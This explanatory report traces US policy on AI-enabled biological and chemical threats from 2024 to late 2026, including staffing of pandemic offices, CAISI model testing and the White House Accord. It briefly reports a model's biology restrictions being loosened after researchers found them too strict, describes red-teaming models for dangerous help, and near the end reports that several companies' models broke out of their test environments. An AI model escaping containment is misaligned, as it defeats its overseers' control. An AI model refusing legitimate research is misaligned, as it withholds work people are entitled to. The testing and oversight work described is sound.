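Callahan's office wrote the 24-page report on AI and CBRN threats. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the office finished it in late April 2024 and published it on June 21. According to FedScoop, the office released it apparently because presidential advisers suggested doing so.

The office's main conclusion was that AI could make attacks easier to plan and carry out. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes its warning about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". According to Axios' account of the report, *DHS* (2024), AI lowers the barrier to designing new molecules, but some chemical and biological models of the time often failed, produced false information or relied on doubtful data. Access to a laboratory was also still an obstacle.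 Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) cites the report's qualification, though, that cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely, might let somebody develop parts of a weapon unnoticed.

The office also concluded that the government's existing rules on biological and chemical security, and their enforcement, had known weaknesses, so wider use of AI could make both deliberate and accidental harm more likely. It found no overarching legal framework for AI research and warned that spreading the work across agencies made it harder to share information.

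Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing these models, including requirements for safety tests. The office mostly recommended guidance and common standards. It proposed criteria for keeping some sequence data, such as data linked to a germ's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers could use for training. It also proposed that companies offering high-risk tools check who their customers are, and that outside experts test models before release under a standard procedure, with agreed thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".

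Two less prominent recommendations might have made more difference to the biosecurity offices. One was to train model testers on specific dangerous materials and ways of spreading them, if they passed background checks or obtained security clearances, so that testers outside government would have to guess less about what a real attacker lacks. The other was to add AI to the plan for carrying out the national biodefence strategy. The NSC biodefence directorate reviewed that plan with the departments every quarter, so AI would have become part of its routine work.

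The office also wanted AI tools for defence, for example to trace an attack to its source or check whether countries complied with weapons treaties. None of the recommendations was binding. Defense One quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the office would explore how to carry them out through existing coordination groups and efforts led by the White House.

The report came out before nearly all the trials and virology tests that now make up the evidence on uplift, so it relied mostly on expert judgment. Its remarks about unreliable models quickly became outdated, but the weaknesses it found in the rules have held up better because they don't depend on how good the models are.

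### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

Biden's 2023 order also called for a national security memorandum on AI. NSC staff delivered it to him in July 2024, according to MeriTalk, and he signed it that October. The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) the main government contact for AI companies. The institute led voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, while the security agencies were to handle tests that needed classified information.

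| Threat | Unclassified testing | Classified testing | Deadline for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency | Ability to run tests by February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy department | Energy department | Ability to run tests by February 21, 2025, if possible |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy and homeland security departments and the institute, planning together | Roadmap by May 22, 2025; pilot project by July 21, 2025 |

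Biology was the least developed part of this scheme. The National Security Agency had expertise and classified data on cyberattacks, as the energy department did on nuclear weapons, but no single agency had both for biology. Three bodies therefore had seven months to write a plan in consultation with the Pentagon, and the energy department had nine months to set up a pilot project. The homeland security department was also supposed to advise on which tests were feasible and what their results meant.

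In the memorandum, the White House also told the planners to make sure that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as work on offensive weapons. If a secret government laboratory asks a model to design a pathogen, even just to find out whether it can, another country might suspect a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

By April 22, 2025, the AI Safety Institute was to try to test at least two frontier models for dangers including help with biological weapons, and to publish guidance on how developers could measure that risk. It had to report its findings to the president, through the national security adviser, by July and every year after that. Other agencies had to share their test results with the institute within 30 days. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would normally tell the developer.

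A company would have found this simpler than hearing from five agencies. But when the evidence was secret, the institute might have had to tell a company its model was dangerous without being able to fully explain why.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists several further tasks, one of which finally gave the health department a direct role. By June 21, 2025, it was to join the defence, energy and homeland security departments and others in supporting the use of AI for biosecurity, for example in medical countermeasures and better software for screening DNA orders. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and journals together to agree voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data. OSTP, NSC staff and OPPR had until April 17, 2026, to write guidance on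 biological and chemical research done on computers.

All these deadlines fell after Biden left office, but by October 2024 the institute had already signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing models before their release.

### Who held the pen

Biosecurity specialists wrote little of this policy. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, convened top officials from many departments at the White House AI Council, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The Commerce Department's industry and export bureau wrote the reporting rule. OSTP, which works on both AI and biology, wrote the DNA framework. The main exception was the homeland security report, written by specialists in weapons of mass destruction.

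The order's section on CBRN threats mentions OPPR only as a recipient of the National Academies study and of the annual reports on DNA screening. The section doesn't name the NSC biodefence directorate, but it gives the national security adviser some duties, such as helping to coordinate the grant rule. The directorate's staff presumably did some of that work. The order required consultation with the health secretary about DNA screening, but not about the homeland security report or the computing thresholds.

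There were practical reasons for this. OPPR's first director had been in the job for less than three months when Biden signed the order, and the office had no budget of its own. The order also treats AI-enabled biology mainly as a weapons problem, which favored giving the work to the security departments. But the health department's scientists know how laboratory work goes wrong, which helps in judging a model's advice. Other departments could still consult them, and perhaps did, but the order did not require this for the threat report.

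Under the 2024 memorandum, OPPR was to help write one document, the guidance on computer-based research. The guidance had the latest deadline of all the biological tasks.

### What outlasted the orders

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Six months earlier, Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) had suggested that the order would be much harder for a new Trump administration to repeal if agencies had already finished most of its tasks. This was partly right. Revoking the order took only one signature, but finished documents and signed contracts lasted better than continuing duties.

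The National Academies published their study two months after the revocation. The homeland security report remained available as nonbinding advice. OSTP's DNA framework stayed in place until May 2025, when Trump told the office to revise or replace it.

The duty to report on powerful models ended with the order. A president can still use the Defense Production Act to demand the same information, but Commerce no longer had instructions to collect it, and its proposed rule had taken its main terms from the order. The Department of Homeland Security also lost its instruction to report annually on DNA screening, probably before it had written the first report.

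A second order, in January 2025, required senior officials to review the measures agencies had already taken under Biden to regulate advanced AI models and drop the ones that conflicted with the new policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as telling officials to terminate all of those measures, but the order's wording left them more discretion.

The 2024 memorandum lasted longer. Before the inauguration, LawAI, a legal research group, noted that Trump could rescind it on his first day but that presidents tend to keep more of their predecessors' national security policy. He left it in place for more than sixteen months, during which all its biological deadlines passed. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of them the agencies met. The roadmap for classified testing, for example, was meant for the national security adviser, not the public.

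In early June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The administration argues that earlier presidents "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the armed forces and intelligence agencies in adopting AI.

Trump's memorandum is mainly about how those agencies buy, use and secure AI. He didn't address it to the commerce or health secretary, and its public text doesn't assign anyone to test models for biological danger. A classified annex was due within 90 days and could include such an assignment. CAISI no longer has the document that Biden's White House called its "formal charter", but it still tests models under voluntary agreements. Trump's Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI doesn't obviously fill the gap. According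 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order focuses primarily on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

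## What has happened to the offices since January 2025?

By the end of July 2025, almost everyone who had worked on biological threats in the White House was gone. OPPR, the White House pandemic office, stood empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak, the Trump administration borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to lead OPPR and brought an epidemiologist back to the NSC. Brenner became acting head of the FDA on November 30, and it is unclear who runs OPPR now. Meanwhile, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security broke up their units for biological threats.

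### Which job Gerald Parker had

In early 2025, CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* reported, citing two US officials, that Trump had chosen Parker to lead OPPR. Parker is a veterinarian who once commanded the Army's infectious-disease research institute. Specialists greeted his selection with "palpable relief", according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025).

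Parker instead became head of the NSC biodefence directorate. Goodman soon reported his title as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. One of OPPR's former leaders, writing in Think Global Health, confirmed that the OPPR appointment "never came to fruition". Officials told STAT the same thing and added that the White House had never corrected the early reports. NOTUS was still calling Parker the OPPR appointee that September.

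The title matters because Congress set up OPPR to be accountable to it, and the NSC isn't accountable in the same way. Senator Murray objected that Trump had in effect moved a statutory office into the NSC. Panjabi was less concerned, and told Goodman that having "one person, in one office" was good. The arrangement had some merit. Parker attended the bird flu meetings, took over some of OPPR's work and supervised its last staff member, so for a few months the White House had a single official for biological threats, whereas under Biden it had two with overlapping duties.

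But Parker had almost no staff. According to STAT's article, which the newsletter writer hogvet51 quotes in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, he spent months trying to build up the directorate but could not bring in more officials. By the end he had no administrative staff either. A person familiar with the situation compared him to a man "sitting next to the light tower when it's off". He resigned in late July 2025, the same month that OpenAI first treated one of its products as highly capable in biology.

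The White House called STAT's claim of lost expertise "fake news" and said that the biosecurity portfolio had moved to the Homeland Security Council. Trump's January memorandum had given that council and the NSC a single staff, so the move would not have added staff. But several officials told STAT that the directorate wasn't functioning.

### How many people were left

Published staff counts look inconsistent mainly because they cover different offices and months.

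| Date | OPPR | NSC biodefence staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 to just over 20 | Perhaps 10 to 15, including any specialists elsewhere in the White House |
| January 20, 2025 | 6 | A small team |
| Around March 2025 | 1 | Parker and a small team |
| End of June 2025 | 0 | Parker and a shrinking team |
| End of July 2025 | 0 | 1 part-timer |
| July 2026 | 1 (Brenner) | 1 (Rachel Idowu), plus a few people working on Ebola |

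The largest published staffing figure comes from *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Three former officials told the Post that as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The table's 2024 estimate assumes that 15 to 20 of them were in OPPR, which leaves 10 to 15 for the NSC directorate and everyone else.

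SEJ repeats a count of 15 employees at OPPR in 2024 and two in 2026. But NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* describes one official at OPPR and one at the NSC, so the "two" seems to cover both offices. If so, it should be compared with their earlier combined staff of 30, and the fall was steeper than SEJ's figures suggest.

Much of the drop in OPPR's staff looks like the usual departure of borrowed staff when a president leaves, though it was unusual that nobody replaced them. Most of OPPR's people were on loan from other agencies, only six remained when Trump took over, and Friedrichs told Goodman that nearly all had gone on to other opportunities. NOTUS reported in September 2025 that the administration had fired most of OPPR's employees and the NSC's biosecurity staff, which seems too simple, at least for OPPR.

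Trump had said in an April 2024 interview with *Time* that he would probably disband the office, because it was expensive and pandemics were hard to predict. The statute kept him from abolishing it, but he could leave it unstaffed.

The handover was poor, though some of OPPR's work survived it. Friedrichs never got to brief Parker, but he took OPPR's outbreak playbook to an exercise for the incoming Cabinet in the week before the inauguration. He told NOTUS that every member came except Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the future health secretary. When OPPR was winding down, the playbook went to the NSC. One former official thought Trump's staff had since "pulled it out", but did not know how closely they followed it. In July 2026, American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, asked OPPR and the health department for the current plans. American Oversight (2026) said when it announced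 the requests that it was unclear what guidance, if any, had replaced the old playbooks.

### Two appointments in July 2026

Laboratories confirmed the new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on May 15, 2026. By July 25 there had been 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths, and no vaccine was available for the species of virus involved. The administration was also dealing with a record measles outbreak and with hantavirus on a cruise ship.

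In early July the White House put Brenner in charge of OPPR, on loan from the health department. Idowu, a career CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse, a more junior title than Parker's. A health official told NOTUS that Idowu could "do the work of two or three".

OPPR was much more likely revived in July than in the spring, although The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that it "was resurrected as Ebola spread in Africa this spring". The word "spring" may only describe when the outbreak began. NOTUS, citing Bloomberg, dates Brenner's appointment to early July, and American Oversight called it recent on July 16. KFF still listed the director's post as vacant on June 9, but its list can be out of date. The same version listed Marty Makary as head of the FDA, though he had left in May.

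Brenner, a doctor trained in preventive medicine, had advised OSTP, worked on testing and data during the COVID-19 pandemic and served as the FDA's second-in-command. Two former health officials told NOTUS that she and Idowu were experienced and well placed to help. Her record on vaccines is more awkward, because her post involves helping to decide which ones the government should buy. In April 2025 she told FDA officials to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The agency approved it the next month with restrictions. She also wrote in a memo that there was no evidence COVID-19 vaccines benefit anyone under 18, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*.

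A former official read her appointment as a sign that the administration wanted somebody it trusted at OPPR. That could help, because the director can't give orders, and a trusted director with no staff may get more done than a distrusted one with a staff of twenty. The trust is less helpful if the president trusts the director partly because they agree on vaccines.

Brenner had been in the job for less than five months before her FDA appointment. KFF still listed her as OPPR director on November 10. The ABC News and CIDRAP reports on her move don't mention OPPR or name a successor there. If she has kept both posts, the pandemic office's director has a main job running a large regulator. If she has left OPPR, the office may be empty again. The separate post of US coordinator for global health security was vacant in both June and November.

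### Did the empty offices slow the Ebola response?

The best evidence on this is more favourable to the administration than its critics might expect. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) finds that the speed of the US Ebola response in its first two months in 2026 was "on par" with the same stage of the 2014 and 2018 responses.

| | 2014, West Africa | 2018, Congo | 2026, Congo |
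|---|---|---|---|
| CDC activates its emergency centre | 110 days after confirmation | About 10 months after the outbreak began | 2 days after confirmation |
| Early US money | $21 million in six months | $98 million in about a year | $375 million pledged in two months |
| White House coordinator | Named in October, seven months in | None at the NSC | None at first; bioresponse director in July |

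The government started its response quickly even though nobody at the NSC was assigned to the subject. The State Department announced its first $23 million four days after laboratories confirmed the virus.

In *America knows how to defeat Ebola*, Cameron and J. Stephen Morrison describe the same weeks as a "sluggish start" with "costly early delays". Cameron is the former head of the NSC directorate. Morrison is at CSIS and is not the Tim Morrison who defended the 2018 merger. They don't say how long the delays lasted or what harm they did, so the charge is hard to check against KFF's dates. They complain more specifically that the CDC's experts were absent from the team managing the outbreak for the World Health Organization and its African partners. That absence follows from Trump's withdrawal of the US from the WHO, and a full NSC directorate couldn't have prevented it.

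KFF's comparison of dates and dollar amounts doesn't show whether departments were working from one plan. KFF warns that weak coordination could matter more if the outbreak is prolonged. Marco Rubio said in June that the administration was considering an Ebola coordinator. During an earlier, much smaller Ebola outbreak in September 2025, John Lowe, who helps lead the network of American hospitals equipped for dangerous pathogens, told NOTUS that "the conversations are happening" between agencies but without the usual structure. Lowe attributed some of the delay to turmoil at the CDC after the administration dismissed its director. A senior official wouldn't tell NOTUS who in the White House was working on the response.

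The agencies also know Ebola well. No department has dealt with an AI-designed pathogen, and several would have a claim to lead the response. The White House staff would probably matter more in that case, so a fast start on Ebola is little evidence of how well the government would handle such a pathogen without them.

### Changes in the departments

The State Department led the Ebola response because the administration dissolved USAID in 2025. USAID, the foreign aid agency, had led the earlier Ebola responses. According to KFF, the two State Department bureaus that took over have lost staff.

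In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that her office (ODNI) would move the work of its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other units. The centre was set up in 2005 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and "biosecurity" was added to its name during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a fact sheet, ODNI estimated the saving at about $29 million a year, out of more than $700 million from the whole reorganization. It said the centre was redundant because analysts on the National Intelligence Council already followed weapons proliferation, and that taking action on global health was well outside the office's core mission.

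Each reason is sensible if analysts can tell an attack from a natural outbreak, but this is often hard at first. A few people with a chatbot and a rented laboratory would also look little like the state weapons programmes that proliferation analysts usually follow. Gabbard promised to keep the centre's "core functions and expertise", but the fact sheet doesn't say how many biological specialists would stay.

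The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was a bigger loss for AI policy, since it had written the 2024 report on AI and weapons. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* put its size at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The office was legally vulnerable because its authorization had come up for renewal in 2023 and Senator Rand Paul had held up the renewal. In April 2025, The Hill published *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, in which the office's most recent head argued for keeping it.

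Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that Congress closed the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office through the department's 2026 spending law, which distributed the office's functions, money and people across the department. The training group, for example, went to FEMA. A civil servant now coordinates the work that an assistant secretary used to lead, and will presumably have less access to Cabinet secretaries. Congress can therefore close an office even if a statute like OPPR's protects it from the president.

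At least one planned change seems not to have lasted. In March 2025, STAT reported a plan to split up ASPR by moving its emergency responders into the CDC and its medical development arm, BARDA, into a new office. KFF's November 2026 list still shows ASPR as a separate body with BARDA inside it.

The offices' personnel changed more than their structure did. Between June and November, KFF's lists show new leaders at the CDC and at NIAID, the government's infectious-disease research institute, and a new principal deputy at ASPR. The CDC's influenza division, which had a director in June, had none in November.

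### The money

Biosecurity budgets have fallen much less than the number of White House biosecurity staff. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The administration has proposed further cuts. In a separate analysis of Trump's latest budget request, the council concluded that the proposed funding didn't match the administration's statements about biosecurity.

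The slight difference in the total may hide much larger changes. The council also says that cuts and reorganizations have "restricted and eliminated key programs" and made the budget harder to follow. When a program moves to another agency, its old budget line disappears whether or not anyone still does the work, so the total is at best a rough guide to how much work continues.

ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* asks for $3.3 billion, which is $355 million, or about 10 percent, less than Congress provided for 2026. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that health officials, meanwhile, estimated that BARDA, which is only one part of ASPR, needed $33.2 billion over three years. That is about six times the $5.3 billion it would get if funding stayed at its 2026 level, though the estimate is the agencies' own and may be too high.

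Congress decides whether proposed cuts take effect. The White House can also request money once an emergency begins. In June 2026 it asked for $1.4 billion for Ebola, which Congress had not approved by July.

### The administration's case

Asked about staffing in July 2026, a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness "together", in partnership with the agencies. The NSC and the Homeland Security Council share a staff. Sharing the work is reasonable because the subject is partly foreign and partly domestic, but it doesn't settle who decides when departments disagree. A former official told NOTUS that the agencies sometimes need somebody to "break the tie and say who's in charge".

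In August, an administration official gave the Post a different answer. The official said that the Biden-era policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA was inadequate and technically limited despite all the staff who had worked on it, and that the administration was strengthening it. The official didn't address the staffing changes. The point about results is fair, since 30 people can write a weak policy, but it is less persuasive because the smaller staff hasn't produced a stronger one.

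The Atlantic Council's commentary of September 2026 offers the best outside defence of the reorganization. It argues that presidents have arranged this work differently since at least the 1918 influenza, and that a new arrangement shouldn't immediately count as evidence of weaker preparedness. It also says that moving pandemic work into the NSC has a benefit, because a separate OPPR had divided that work from the rest of biodefence. But it argues that the staff cuts do Trump a disservice, and calls for more NSC staff on biodefence, with the national security adviser in charge.

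That argument fits the first half of 2025, when Parker held both portfolios, but fits the following year poorly because the directorate that was supposed to take over OPPR's work had lost its own staff. In July 2026 the administration again had someone at each office, which suggests that it did not care much about merging them.

### Did turnover delay the policies?

In May 2025 Trump ordered new policies on risky pathogen research and DNA screening, with deadlines that began in August. The deadlines passed, and a former official told NOTUS in July 2026 that the policies were late "because the people who work these issues at NSC and OSTP keep turning over".

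The timing supports this. Parker resigned within days of the first deadline, and the Post's sources describe a small, changing group of temporary staff after that, with periods when nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. In 2018, during the first Trump administration, Bolton closed the directorate, but most of its experts stayed and the national biodefence strategy came out four months later. In 2025 the experts left too, and the policies stalled. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that losing the specialists does more damage than reorganizing the offices.

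Turnover doesn't fully explain the delays. Biden's officials had plenty of staff and still let the start of their own DNA-screening rule for grant recipients slip from October 2024 into 2025. The research policy came out in the summer of 2026, but the screening policy still hadn't come out in late August, even though the same depleted offices were responsible for both. (Brenner and Idowu can't have had much to do with the research policy, having arrived only weeks earlier to deal with Ebola.) The White House says it wanted a stronger screening policy than Biden's, and a more ambitious rule gives departments and companies more to argue about.

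The former specialists making the claim also have some stake in it, since they are arguing that the government needs specialists. They spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge how close they were to the drafting, although several of those who talked to the Post had worked for both Trump and Biden. Turnover probably delayed the policies, by anywhere from weeks to most of a year depending on what state the drafts were in when Parker left. The White House hasn't published those drafts.

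## How do AI companies and government biosecurity experts work together?

Government biosecurity experts mostly get to examine a new AI model because its developer allows it. The developer gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to the model, and CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies. Companies also brief officials directly and offer them AI tools for biological defence. In 2026 the White House became much more interested in seeing models before release, mainly because new models had become good at hacking. Officials cannot block a release under any of these arrangements.

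### From the company to CAISI

Suppose a company finds, two months before it plans to release a model, that the model can troubleshoot virology experiments better than most specialists. The company adds filters and trains the model to refuse some requests. It must then decide whether these protections are good enough, and it may want a second opinion from people who know more about weapons than its staff do.

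The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its first agreements with companies, in 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

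The agreements let CAISI examine a model before and after its release and do research with the company. They also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

Companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers would otherwise have trouble telling whether a model can't answer a question or is refusing to. Suppose the ordinary version of a model answers 3 of 50 dangerous questions. It might be able to answer only those 3, or it might be able to answer 45 and refuse 42 of them. In the first case, a user who gets around the safeguards gains very little. In the second, the safeguards provide nearly all of the public's protection, and the testers should spend most of their time trying to break them.

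Tests after release are useful because the product keeps changing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model in August 2026, after researchers complained that they were too strict. An evaluation from July might still describe the model's knowledge correctly, but it would be out of date on what an ordinary user could get from the model. Users also discover new ways around filters, and developers connect old models to new tools.

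### How other agencies' experts take part

CAISI gets most of its outside expertise through a group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group on November 20, 2024, less than a month after Biden signed his national security memorandum on AI. (*US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, calls the group new, but it was nearly eighteen months old by then.)

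The group's original members came from NIH, the homeland security department, the Pentagon (including its National Security Agency) and the energy department, which brought in ten of its laboratories. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024). Members provide specialists and technical facilities, help design new tests, and take part in red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, as an attacker would.

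For example, a biologist at one of the laboratories might give the model a problem that a past weapons programme faced and judge whether the model's answer would have worked. If the details were secret, the test would have to run on a classified system.

Public health had a small part in the original group. NIH, which mainly funds research, was the only member from the health department, and the CDC, ASPR, the FBI and the Agriculture Department were not on NIST's list. Some of these may have joined since, as the group had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, but the announcement doesn't name the new ones. NIH is a sensible choice for judging whether an experiment would work, but other agencies know more about how fast an outbreak would spread and whether hospitals could cope. Testers need that knowledge to estimate how much harm a capability could do.

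TRAINS and CAISI's agreements also don't cover many of the biological AI tools that universities and research institutes release for free, such as a protein-design model that a professor posts online. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled biological attacks, worries more about these open tools and datasets than about those drug companies keep private. Guerra told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that scientists should get tiered access, so that only legitimate researchers could use the data most easily misused.

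### Who sees the results, and who could stop a release

CAISI tells the company what it found, and NIST says the exchange is meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Experts in other agencies see at least some of the work because they help carry it out. Biden's 2024 memorandum also required a yearly report to the president, but the memorandum is no longer in force.

The route to the White House now seems less formal. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. White House staff may want a release to go ahead for economic reasons, or may be feuding with the company, and testers who report to them could feel pressure to understate or overstate a finding. But there is a good argument for direct contact, because somebody has to bring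 the departments together quickly if a test finds something alarming, and CAISI can't do that from inside a standards institute.

The public learns very little about this work. NIST has announced which companies signed agreements and roughly how many evaluations CAISI has done. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but that the administration hadn't disclosed the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose after a bad result. The AI Safety Institute was more open in late 2024, when it and its British counterpart published reports on joint tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models, including biology tests.

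Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the questions that most worry weapons experts would help an attacker, and a company could train its next model to do well on them. But officials could explain how long a review lasts, who sees the findings and what happens if a model does badly, without revealing dangerous biology.

If CAISI told the imaginary company in May that its filters didn't work, the company could fix them, delay the model or release it in June anyway. It would probably listen, because ignoring a government warning would leave it in a terrible position if somebody later used the model in an attack, and because the government is a large customer. Outside testers can also have influence without legal power. SecureBio had no authority over OpenAI, but its warning about DNA screening led the company to strengthen GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. A president who wanted to stop a determined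 company might try emergency powers or export controls, but that would probably end in court.

### How hacking revived government review

The Trump administration supported testing well before it made much effort to get early access to models. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan was mostly about speeding up AI development, but it included sections on biosecurity and on evaluating frontier models. The biosecurity section was mainly about screening orders for synthetic DNA, but it also recommended that CAISI and the security agencies keep building and updating tests. The evaluation section put CAISI in charge of working with agencies that had relevant expertise to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with biological weapons.

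According to the plan, American models were ahead, so their risks were a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. This is a reason to test American models even if one fully trusts their makers. The argument has since become more persuasive. In July 2026, OpenAI said that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, didn't appear to have the same protections as American ones.

The plan made recommendations, and the administration still mainly wanted to remove obstacles for AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the change to the spring of 2026, when a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks. Officials then embraced the kind of oversight of unreleased models that they had previously rejected.

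In May the White House was considering an executive order that would have required developers to get approval before deploying a model. The order on advanced AI that Trump signed on June 2 only "encourages" developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

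The 30 days before a model's public release are more useful for countering hacking than biological threats. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operator may be able to patch it in that time, but nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine in a month. The companies that screen DNA orders are the closest biological equivalent to the grid operator, because they can update their software, as they did after the Microsoft study. It isn't clear whether they count as critical infrastructure under the order. For most biological dangers, the developer can best use the 30 days to fix the model's safeguards.

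The administration kept the rules for these reviews confidential. In a September 9 letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups thanked Trump for his work on AI safety but said that the framework "must be public". Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had quietly encouraged the reviews. Trump's adviser David Sacks and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael worried more that oversight would slow development or reduce competition.

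### Does the White House Accord cover biology?

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). The accord asks companies to set up four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The internal controls should cover risks "involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

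Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text leaves open whether the measures could later become law.

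The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories, which by then included xAI's owner SpaceX, met administration officials. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed on. The last column below describes how each promise could apply to biology, since the published commitments don't cover that.

| Commitment | Deadline | Possible use in biology |
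|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | December 31, 2026 | Check whether filters catch dangerous requests |
| Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | Get independent biologists to try to break the filters |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Say which biological abilities need stronger protection |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 | Set a refusal rate that a model must reach before release |
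| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Tell directors about failures that staff haven't fixed |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the audit itself has no deadline. The choice of auditor will matter a great deal for biology, because a firm that is good at checking company procedures could confirm that a biological filter exists and that staff review its alerts without knowing whether it blocks the right things. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so one company's could be much weaker than another's, although the signatories have promised to meet regularly and develop common ones.

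The White House's December statement emphasized a different danger. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the statement as saying that controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The quotation omits some words after "critical areas", and those words may mention biology. Still, models from several companies had just broken out of their test environments, and the accord was clearly written with those incidents in mind.

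### What the AI task force has said about biology

A new White House group that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, is overseeing the accord. The other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

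None of the four runs a health or biodefence agency, and the office Clayton directs began breaking up its biosecurity centre the year before he took over. Michael Kratsios, whose science office, OSTP, has been working on the DNA screening rules, did attend the December meeting.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force, at its first official meeting on October 15, commissioned a report from the president's outside science advisers on three areas of AI risk, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications". The task force has 120 days to finish its own work, so its deadline is about February 12, 2027. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

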